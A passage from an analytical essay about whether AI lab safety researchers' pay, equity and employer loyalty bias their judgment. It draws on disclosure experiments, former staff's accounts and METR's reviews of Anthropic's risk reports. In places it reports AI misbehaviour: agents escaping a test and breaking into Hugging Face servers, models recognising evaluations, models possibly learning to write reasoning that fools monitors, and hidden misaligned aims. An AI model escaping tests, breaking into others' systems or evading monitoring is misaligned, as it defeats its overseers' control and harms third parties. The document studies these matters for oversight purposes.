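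The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but they badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their figure by about $130,000, but their figure was $4.2 million below the professors'. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this "moral seduction", in which professionals often don't notice how far a conflict has compromised them. So it is not very reassuring when lab employees can't recall their shares ever affecting an argument, since the agents probably couldn't have recalled when their role changed their estimates either.

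### When disclosure makes advice worse

Nora could tell her readers that she owns shares and let them take that into account. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested how well such disclosure works, using 147 students and six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from a few feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value. Estimators earned more for guessing accurately. Some advisers were paid more if the estimator was accurate, and others if the estimator guessed too high.

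The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain, who also reported the experiment in his dissertation, gives these figures:

| What the adviser wanted | Did the estimator know? | Average advice | How far advice exceeded the adviser's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | Yes | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| A high guess | No | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| A high guess | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosing the conflict more than doubled the exaggeration. Estimators who knew about it discounted the advice more, but the extra discount was less than $2.50, while the advice had risen by $4. They guessed less accurately and earned less money than estimators who did not know about the conflict.

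The researchers suggest that this may happen because some advisers exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and some feel free to mislead people who have been warned. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) got similar results with guesses about house prices, and found that people thought it less unethical to mislead someone after disclosing a conflict. When researchers later repeated the house-price experiment, advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure, but there was little or no sign that disclosure made the estimators' guesses worse. Nora may therefore argue her case harder after disclosing her shares, but it is less clear that her readers will be worse off.

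Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who hears it. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people chose between two prize draws, one of them clearly better. Some advisers gained only if the person picked the worse draw. Of the people advised to pick it, 52% did so when they didn't know about the conflict and 81% did so when the adviser told them. Those who were told trusted the advice less, but turning it down felt like calling the adviser corrupt. The pressure eased when somebody else revealed the conflict, or when people could choose in private. Most people read Nora's post in private, so this pressure matters less for them than for a friend who asks her over dinner whether to apply to her lab.

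### When disclosure helps

Later experiments found more benefit from disclosure. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can reduce bias when advisers think the norm is to put clients first, and increase bias when they think everyone looks after themselves. Other researchers found that disclosure helped when advisers had a reputation to protect or when clients could punish bad advice.

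Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that these results apply to medicine. In most of the experiments, advisers knew the right answer well enough that bad advice was plainly a lie, and disclosure made lying riskier. A doctor who sincerely believes in the drug she is paid to promote isn't lying, so disclosure doesn't add that risk for her. Cain was defending his own earlier work, but the argument is good. It also applies to safety researchers at AI companies, since their critics mostly accuse them of fooling themselves. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also complicate the optimistic results. In their experiment, advisers with reputations to protect gave less self-serving advice only when their conflict was not disclosed.

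Disclosure looks more useful where people can still avoid the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* describes three experiments with real money in which knowing they would have to disclose a conflict could deter advisers from accepting one. Doctors can't easily avoid being paid for treating patients, but a safety researcher could ask for cash instead of shares. If labs had to publish the stockholdings of everyone who signs off on a model's safety, some of those people might decide not to own any stock.

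It also helps to give the information to someone who has the time and the duty to use it. Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) ran a field experiment with real patients, reported in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*. They concluded that disclosure was not a complete solution if the aim was for patients to allow for their doctor's possible bias. By contrast, independent reviewers at the research organization RAND received the full declaration of the authors' financial and institutional interests when they reviewed *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda. They had to check whether the interviews, workshops or scoring favored anyone with a conflict, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. Nora's readers get one sentence about her shares and have to guess how much to discount her conclusions.

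Readers of a conflicted expert could at least read an unconflicted one as well. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave less weight to conflicted advice when they also had unconflicted advice, but only if they received both at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was slanted.

### What companies and universities study

Research on AI safety has no evidence about the effect of payment on conclusions as clear as the passive smoking reviews. Recent comparisons of company and university work are mostly about which topics people study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Companies concentrated on alignment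 and on testing models before release, and by the end of the period they had largely left ethics and bias to academics.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all 9,439 generative AI papers from these institutions for subjects they considered high-risk once a product is in use. They found such subjects in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The table below shows rates calculated from some of their counts. "Behavior" covers persuasion, addictive features, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (getting a high score in training without doing the task properly).

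| Subject | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Accuracy, such as made-up facts and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Behavior | 4 | 4 |
| Audits, disclosure and standards | 4 | 5 |

Some of these differences seem to have commercial causes. Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate, perhaps because made-up facts annoy paying customers. They wrote about misinformation, which often hurts people who aren't customers, a third as often as universities did. But several of these universities have medical schools, which probably explains much of the gap in medicine. The two groups wrote about behavior at about the same low rate, even though a company might most want to avoid bad news on that topic.

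Neither group had published anything in the sample on addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots. *Brainrot* (2026) similarly argues that both AI companies and the wider technical community overlook addiction and the loss of skills people stop practicing. Company pay can't fully explain a gap that is just as wide among people the companies don't employ, though some academics take industry money too.

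The counts are also rough because they come from keywords in titles and abstracts, and several of the company figures rest on fewer than ten papers. They leave out system cards, the reports that labs publish alongside new models, where companies discuss risks such as persuasion. The database also lacks the main InstructGPT paper, which has about 13,000 citations. Strauss and colleagues recommend that AI companies disclose more, and they work for a project that campaigns for this.

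They blame both commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology, a preoccupation with existential risk. These two explanations have very different implications for motivated reasoning. A researcher who thinks AI may kill everyone will study alignment before copyright wherever she works, and she may have held that belief before any lab offered her a job. Separating the two explanations would require comparing company researchers with academics who are equally worried about extinction.

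Companies' choices about what to study have a lot of influence. Their generative AI papers received 78 citations each on average, compared with 22 for universities' papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) also found that company-funded work was cited more, and that it was more insular. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) counted 248 sources that evaluated AI's social effects after a model's release, and 211 were entirely the work of third parties. But only the companies have full records of how people use their products, so outsiders often can't study the questions that companies leave alone. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study, several experts doubted the neutrality of industry research, yet industry has data that academics badly want.

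Social media research shows how this could develop. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that 20% of papers in leading journals had industry ties that a reader could identify, and that about half had ties when undisclosed ones were included. The papers with ties had about twice the impact of independent work and focused less on the effects of whole platforms. Even if each of those papers is sound, the field could still learn little about the question that companies would least like it to answer.

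None of these studies compares conclusions. An AI safety version of Barnes and Bero's passive smoking study would need a question that many company and university researchers have reviewed, such as whether a model's written reasoning reliably predicts what it will do. Raters who didn't know the authors' employers could then record each review's answer and grade its quality. This would be inexpensive and far more informative than counting topics.

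### How far the comparison with medicine goes

If a company exaggerates a drug's benefits, independent researchers can find out by running another trial and counting the outcomes. Bias is harder to detect in AI safety, because nobody can count the catastrophes that a safety researcher's work prevented, but that doesn't make it less likely. Cain and Banker think objectivity is hardest in gray areas, where the self-serving answer could easily be the right one, and almost every big question about working at a lab is like that.

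A scientist who develops a heart drug generally hopes it works, while many safety researchers joined a lab because they feared what it was building. Carlsmith, for example, announced his job in a post where he also said how dangerous he thought the technology was. Such researchers may not be as eager to clear their employer's product as the tobacco industry's reviewers were.

Their careers also reward different findings. A sponsor gains little from a trial in which its drug fails, but a safety researcher who catches a model deceiving its users has a paper that will be widely read in the field. If anything, this could push published work on individual models toward alarm. The incentives are more worrying when a researcher considers whether the lab should keep building such models and whether she should keep helping. She can publish an alarming paper without answering either question, and she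 can easily take the paper as proof that the lab needs her.

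## What staff say after leaving, and what they may say before

A researcher who leaves a lab loses its salary and daily contact with its staff, so she may see more clearly how both affected her judgment. Shaya Zarkesh, who left Anthropic around the end of August 2026, wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that he "didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left". He had joined in October 2024, did research on training models to use computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. He quit partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

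Zarkesh worked on making models more capable, so he isn't a typical safety researcher. But he joined because he believed Anthropic's leaders and staff cared deeply about the world and understood the danger, a reason many safety researchers would recognize.

### A reason to think badly of rivals

Anthropic justifies building ever more capable models largely by arguing that it can't trust anyone else to lead. Zarkesh worries that this gives the company a reason to keep a low opinion of its rivals, especially OpenAI and Sam Altman. The better Anthropic's staff think of OpenAI, the harder it is to defend their own speed. Zarkesh had been proud of his work, but as he saw competitors come to share many of Anthropic's concerns, he found it harder to dismiss the possibility that he had made the world worse.

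Zarkesh's accusation is more specific than most accusations of motivated reasoning because he identifies the belief he thinks the incentive distorts. Kulveit worries that lab staff come to see their work as harmless or helpful. In Zarkesh's version, they can still believe that AI may kill everyone, as long as they also believe other companies would handle it worse.

Zarkesh also points to changes that readers can check for themselves. Like Ngo, he notes that Anthropic gave up its early reluctance to advance capabilities. He writes that the company went from staying near the frontier without accelerating it to considering a push toward self-improving AI desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. These changes could be sensible responses to what other companies did, so they don't prove his explanation. He also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit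 for costly decisions, such as delaying its next big training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety.

Zarkesh called the company's culture a "hive mind" while he worked there, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. But he hadn't realized that its distrust might be turning its most important partners into enemies. So he had noticed the conformity but not how it was affecting his own view of other labs.

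His letter is direct testimony that working at a lab can change a person's mind. It also supports the idea that labs hire people who already agree, since he thinks Anthropic selects for altruistic staff who share many biases. But in the months since he left, he has had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, and these may have corrected his old bias or given him a new one.

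A researcher could test his theory using a recent disclosure by OpenAI. The company published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text. Labs normally guard these figures closely, and Zarkesh calls their publication a "true olive branch", though he admits that OpenAI may expect to benefit from a slowdown agreement based on that measure. The researcher could show the same disclosure to staff at several labs and to outsiders, changing only the name of the company that made it. If Anthropic's staff thought much less of it when it was attributed to OpenAI, and outsiders didn't, Zarkesh would probably be right. If outsiders' opinion of it fell just as much, OpenAI's history would be a better explanation, and Zarkesh accepts that this history gives Anthropic some reason for distrust.

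### Altman seen from two companies

Richard Ngo seems to have made the opposite mistake about Altman while working at OpenAI. He writes in *What just happened?* that he found himself "flinching away" from the possibility of no longer taking Altman at his word when Altman argued that faster progress would reduce an overhang. He thinks people usually defer to the powerful this way, by avoiding thoughts that would make them cynical rather than by planning to flatter anyone. Altman's voice and body language made this easier, because they signal sincerity so strongly that listeners explain away discrepancies.

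Ngo believes he was too trusting of Altman when Altman was his boss, while Zarkesh believes Anthropic, Altman's rival, is too suspicious of him. Each bias suited the employer. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but a general tendency to trust or distrust executives wouldn't explain both. Leaving a lab also doesn't bring everyone to the same view. Ngo now thinks Altman lied about his motives, while Zarkesh wants Anthropic to trust Altman more.

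Ngo also recently reread an old post by Adam Shimi, one of the few early discussions of whether the alignment community should criticize AI companies, and found that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he did so because he was afraid the community would alienate OpenAI. The vote is a small piece of evidence from the time, but he reconstructed his reason for it years later. The episode also shows how a community can discourage criticism without any lab doing anything.

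Ngo left OpenAI mainly because the team led by Miles Brundage was closed, not on principle, as he explained in the comments on his essay. He said he could have stayed, but with much less research freedom. He also said that working at OpenAI had forced him to confront people with hidden motives and taught him to handle them better, but that most alignment researchers there had got worse at it.

### Coxon's unvested shares

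Jacob Coxon gave up more money for his views, or at least did so more visibly. He spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026 with a post that was viewed more than 115 million times. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first".

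Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and its employees must stay for six before any of their shares vest, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Someone who mainly wanted money would have waited two more months, so the timing is good evidence that he meant what he wrote. He still holds shares in OpenAI and could in theory gain by damaging Anthropic, but he criticized OpenAI too.

Giving up shares doesn't make Coxon's predictions more accurate, though. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that it would in the future because he thinks a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He may well be right, but anyone outside the company could make that argument about incentives. His firsthand observations were narrower. He said that models now routinely notice that they are being tested, and that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive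 paranoia" about OpenAI and China that helped justify pushing ahead. Zarkesh described much the same thing in November. He could have read Coxon's interview, so his account isn't fully independent, but two former colleagues criticizing the same belief is stronger evidence than one.

His departure also left Anthropic's remaining staff slightly less doubtful on average, without changing anyone's mind.

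Another Anthropic researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had left that February after two years of work that included defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he praised his colleagues' kindness and sincerity, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in an organization under constant pressure to set aside what matters most. He gave no examples. He had discussed the matter at length in two internal documents, one of them about transparency inside the company, and wanted to share them, but his confidentiality agreements prevented it.

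### Who leaves and who writes about it

Suppose 10 of the 100 safety researchers at Nora's lab leave in a year. Four want to start companies, three are exhausted, and three think the lab is reckless. Two of those last three publish letters, and the other eight leavers say nothing. Everyone who wrote a letter condemned the lab, although only three of the ten left for that reason. The letters are also little evidence about the 90 who stayed. They may be content, or 40 of them may agree with the letters and be waiting for their shares to vest.

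People who leave also have motives. They have made a big decision and want it to have been right, just as Nora did when she joined. Some go on to work for organizations that raise money by warning about AI, and some get far more attention as former insiders than they had before. People a lab has fired may be angry with it.

A confession of past bias deserves some caution too. Confessing is often painful, but it also makes the writer's current opinion sound clear-sighted. Ngo and Zarkesh may be right about what biased their judgment, but a former employee who explains why he used to believe something could also be rationalizing. The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment badly underestimated how much their role had influenced them, and people in the Swedish park survey fluently defended opinions they had never expressed.

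The most useful parts of these accounts are probably the ones that don't help the writer's case. Coxon's case would be stronger if he had seen Anthropic cut corners, so readers can give some weight to his statement that he hadn't. Likewise, Zarkesh's praise for Anthropic's sacrifices makes him more credible.

### Scripted answers at DeepMind

Former employees have also described what they weren't free to say, or what they told others to say. One commenter on *What just happened?*, who worked in DeepMind's communications and policy organization from 2018, recalled that staff there monitored all external communications, both to protect secrets and to avoid bad publicity. They blocked or changed anything that seemed likely to cause controversy. A researcher who caused trouble could expect a stern email or a meeting, and closer monitoring afterwards.

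They gave researchers a rough script for questions about extinction. Researchers were to say that such alarmism wasn't useful and came from science fiction, that some people confused AI with films like *Terminator*, and that DeepMind's AI would be "safe by design" because expert researchers were building it. Researchers were then to steer the conversation toward benefits such as health and climate.

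If this is accurate, a journalist who interviewed ten DeepMind researchers in 2019 could have heard the same reassurance from all ten, whatever they believed. The account describes researchers keeping quiet about their views, since they could follow the script without changing their minds. It also complicates the idea that executives impose such rules to protect profits. The commenter said the resistance came from middle layers of the organization, where people didn't know enough about the technology to see that powerful AI might arrive soon and be dangerous by default. Those people may have believed the script.

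This is one person's memory, but other evidence fits it. In 2022 DeepMind said it had not been involved in a paper on how AI could end humanity, though one of its scientists, Marcus Hutter, had co-written it. DeepMind declined to tell Vice whether it agreed with the paper's conclusions. Dexter Hunter-Torricke, a communications executive who helped craft DeepMind's public messages after ChatGPT came out, told TIME that he had "only told half the story". He quit in 2025 and now campaigns to rein in the industry, so he has a reason to emphasize how much he left out.

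DeepMind has since changed what it says in public. The commenter credited months of internal lobbying, the arrival of safety researchers such as Geoffrey Irving, and a shift in what people considered respectable. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had published a 145-page paper whose examples of severe harm included risks that could "permanently destroy humanity". In August 2026 DeepMind executive Lila Ibrahim told Fortune (2026) that two questions kept her up at night: whether the company was doing everything it could to reduce the risks, and whether it was doing everything it could to make the most of the opportunity. She still brought up the benefits, but staff following the old script would have dismissed the question about risks.

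The commenter also remembered that people at DeepMind gained social standing by echoing a vague distrust of other labs and lost it by proposing to work with them. So Zarkesh's complaint about Anthropic may apply to the industry more widely. Another reader asked, or at least hoped, for more detail, but the commenter had already explained that they wouldn't give any because their communications training was still too ingrained.

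### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed, and those who refused to sign risked losing all their equity, including vested shares. After the journalist Kelsey Piper exposed these terms, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from it.

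Suppose Nora had left on those terms with $10 million in vested shares. Publishing one critical post, even about facts everyone knew, could have cost her all of it. So readers should be careful with anything former OpenAI staff said, or didn't say, before May 2024. Former staff who write publicly usually sound more critical than former staff in general, but this agreement would have made them sound less critical. Many people found Daniel Kokotajlo's criticism credible partly because he had refused to sign.

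The change didn't end confidentiality, which covers secrets rather than opinions. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter arguing that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness but offered few details. The complaint is fair, but the details would also be missing if the signatories' main claim were true. Readers couldn't tell whether the signatories had worse stories they couldn't share or had none.

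Others described restrictions on research. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on publishing work about the risks of advanced AI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. Fortune (2024) also reported that Brundage left that October after more than six years and gave tightening limits on his published research as one reason. He added that people often dismiss warnings from inside the industry as hype, so he expected others to take him more seriously at a nonprofit. Counting the anonymous former employee who described an "enormous apparatus" of reviewers to Transformer, at least three people have described similar pressure at OpenAI, two of them by name.

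### Three researchers fired in October 2026

The clearest recent dispute over what safety staff may say concerns Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported the firings on October 1. On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

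In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in the evaluation group METR to investigate. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no further details. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) recounts. Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter's signatories said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

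OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't say publicly what they had shared.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a rule while trying to make a safety investigation work, and a company can enforce that rule more harshly against people who have annoyed it. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the policy and the messages, and learn what happened to other employees who had shared similar material. If colleagues who disclosed a similar amount to investors or business partners got only a warning, OpenAI's account would look much weaker.

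OpenAI has had a similar dispute before. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave his account of his firing in 2024, which Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #8*. The main official reason was that he had leaked information in a planning document he shared with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner said the company had told him that it fired him, rather than warning him, because of a memo he wrote about its security. This is again one side's account, and two disputes in more than two years don't prove a policy.

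The firings could discourage staff from speaking, whichever side is right. The three wrote that the company's messages about the case had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been normal until the week before. They have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. If Nora doesn't know exactly which conversation with METR got Korbak fired, her safest choice is to talk to METR less. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing examples of what staff may share with outside evaluators, without discussing the three cases.

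### What current staff say openly

Staff at AI companies do speak publicly about the danger in general. When Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Nolan reported that Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Sam Marks, in a thread he posted in a personal capacity, said that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems and that companies keep building them because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

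Two days after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. When he joined, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could die, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Ngo had complained that Christiano didn't criticize OpenAI publicly when he worked there before. Christiano was now warning about the technology, not about OpenAI's conduct, but DeepMind's old script wouldn't have allowed even a warning of that kind.

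Researchers can also influence their employers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes mostly permissive policies that let top researchers criticize rivals and post their opinions on X. Some at OpenAI openly criticized a pro-AI political group, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, later scrapped plans to give it another $25 million. Staff also say they helped push OpenAI toward supporting regulation. A new hire on a work visa probably has much less freedom than these researchers, who are among the most sought-after scientists in the world and whose pay packages can reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

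So fear of speaking can't explain much about what lab staff say on extinction in general, at least at Anthropic. It could still explain why they say so little about particular models, internal decisions and documents like Sharma's. Hubinger can tell the public that the danger is above 10%, but he may not be able to share the evidence needed to judge whether Anthropic is increasing or reducing it.

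Hubinger's estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has no influence on its staff's judgment, either. A high estimate of the danger is compatible with the argument that a careful company should build the technology first, and may even support it. The belief that would threaten Nora's job is that her lab increases the danger, since an employee who believes that has an obvious reason to leave. Axios also notes that a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty, although almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane or a drug. Hubinger may mean something more definite, but a reader can't tell from the number.

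### Asking staff what they believe

Marks wrote that the more senior a lab's employees are, the more worried they are, though this was his impression of his colleagues and not a survey result. If this is true, it counts against the idea that shares and years of service lead people to play down the risk, since senior staff usually have more of both. But many of them joined when hardly anyone except the worried took advanced AI seriously, which could explain the pattern. They may also be more worried because they know more.

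A 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan cites, allows a rough comparison with people elsewhere in the field. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI. Nolan calls this close to Hubinger's estimate, but Hubinger gave a minimum and covered only the next ten years. The survey also came out before or around ChatGPT's launch, and respondents' views may have changed a lot since. We can't tell from one man's 2026 estimate whether lab staff as a group are more or less worried than other researchers.

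Petitions don't show what most lab staff think. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees by its IPO, so most lab staff didn't sign. They may have disagreed, kept quiet or never got round to it.

Besides asking about extinction, a better survey would ask whether closing each of the main labs tomorrow would make a catastrophe more or less likely. Suppose most of Anthropic's staff say that closing Anthropic would raise the risk and closing OpenAI would lower it, and most of OpenAI's staff say the reverse. At least one group must be wrong, whatever the true risk is. Some of that disagreement would arise because people tend to join the lab they already think best, so surveyors would need to ask new employees in their first week and again two years later.

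## What outside review found in companies' written safety arguments

Anthropic, Hubinger's employer, does publish part of the evidence he may not be free to discuss. Since October 2025, it has released long written arguments that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it has let METR read private versions and publish criticisms. Like Nora, the writers work for a company that would lose a lot of money if they reached the opposite conclusion. But METR can compare the public versions with some of what Anthropic left out, and nobody can do that for Nora's post.

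### Anthropic's case for low risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models up to July 15. Anthropic made eight claims to support its view that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. Put simply, it argued that the models probably couldn't carry out complicated harmful plans unnoticed, that they probably had no severe hidden misalignment, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm if they did.

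Anthropic thought it very unlikely that a model had hidden bad aims that affected its behavior everywhere. It gave four reasons: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, how it had trained the current models, and its tests of them. It judged that two of these reasons, each taken alone, made such aims "unlikely" and that the other two made them only "somewhat unlikely". Together the four reasons can make a stronger case, but only if they don't share a flaw.

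For example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has hidden bad aims, and that each of two tests would miss them 30% of the time. If the tests fail independently, two clean results reduce the chance to about 2%. If a model that fools one test always fools the other, the chance falls only to about 7%. Anthropic listed among its own limitations that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, which could cause several tests to fail together.

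Some of the report goes against the company's interest. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating. In a commentary also called *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz gave the company credit for alarming disclosures it could have left out. These included a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources, and training that had put a lot of pressure on what models write in their reasoning. Such training is a problem because Anthropic reads that reasoning to look for bad intentions, and a model graded on it may learn to write whatever looks good, a worry Kulveit has about people too.

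### What METR accepted and what it didn't

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but largely for a different reason. Their best guess was that the risk was low, and they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

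The reason for judging a model's risk to be low matters because Anthropic earns its money by making models more capable. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause one, is misaligned and gets past the safeguards. To use invented numbers, a company puts the chances of these at 2%, 10% and 20%, while a reviewer accepts the 2% but puts the other two at 50% and 60%. Both would call the overall risk low, since the company's figures multiply to 0.04% and the reviewer's to 0.6%. If next year's model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the company's estimate rises to 1% and the reviewer's to 15%. They could therefore agree about today's model and still disagree badly about whether to build the next one.

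Anthropic had also withheld some examples from the public version. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The published argument therefore made Anthropic look safer than the full one did, as one would expect from a conflicted author. But Anthropic may have withheld the examples because showing how monitoring failed could help someone defeat it. In either case, a public reader who checked every step of the published argument would have been too confident in the monitoring.

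For METR's review, Jurkovic and colleagues read only the internal report, and they described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither. METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

### Reviews from 2025 to November 2026

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments several times, and these four reviews show how its opinion of them has changed:

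| Review | What METR saw | METR on the conclusion | METR on Anthropic's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by models | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, interviews | Agreed that risk was very low | Adequate overall, with some overconfidence |
| May 2026, automated research | Report and additional private materials | Agreed that risk was very low | Inadequate |
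| October 2026, misalignment | Internal report only | Best guess was that risk was low | Far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
| November 2026, automated research | Private report and extensive internal data | Agreed that risk was low | Models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

The first review covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described as practice for obligations the company might take on later. The report's four main authors and both internal reviewers, one of whom was Hubinger, worked at Anthropic.

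METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rated 16 of the report's claims, agreeing with 14 and mostly agreeing with the other two. But METR rejected several of the arguments. For example, Anthropic had said its model was easy to trick into breaking its rules, and took this as a sign that the model couldn't carry out complex plans. METR thought this was barely any evidence, because a very capable model might be just as easy to trick. METR also asked Anthropic to state which evidence was critical to its conclusion.

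Anthropic's safety argument improved while METR was reviewing it. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The changes are good for readers, but they make the published report a poor guide to how the company reasoned before the review.

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models wouldn't cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) published reviews of both the original text and a planned revision, and told readers to start with the review of the original. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". That error presumably favored Anthropic's conclusion, but a single error doesn't prove anything about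 motives. METR agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

The largest gap between private and public reasoning concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

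Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out the doubt. A reader checking the published reasoning for mistakes would have found none. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

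METR based its own estimate on a much deeper investigation. Its staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

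Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Worry about a dangerous race and worry about the share price would both be reasons to keep such information secret, so the redactions don't show which motive was stronger. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what they are missing.

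### How independent METR is

In all four reviews, METR criticized the argument but accepted the conclusion that the risk was low. That conclusion may have been right each time. But a reviewer with close ties to a company might also find it easier to criticize a survey than to say that the company's models are dangerous, so METR's own conflicts of interest matter.

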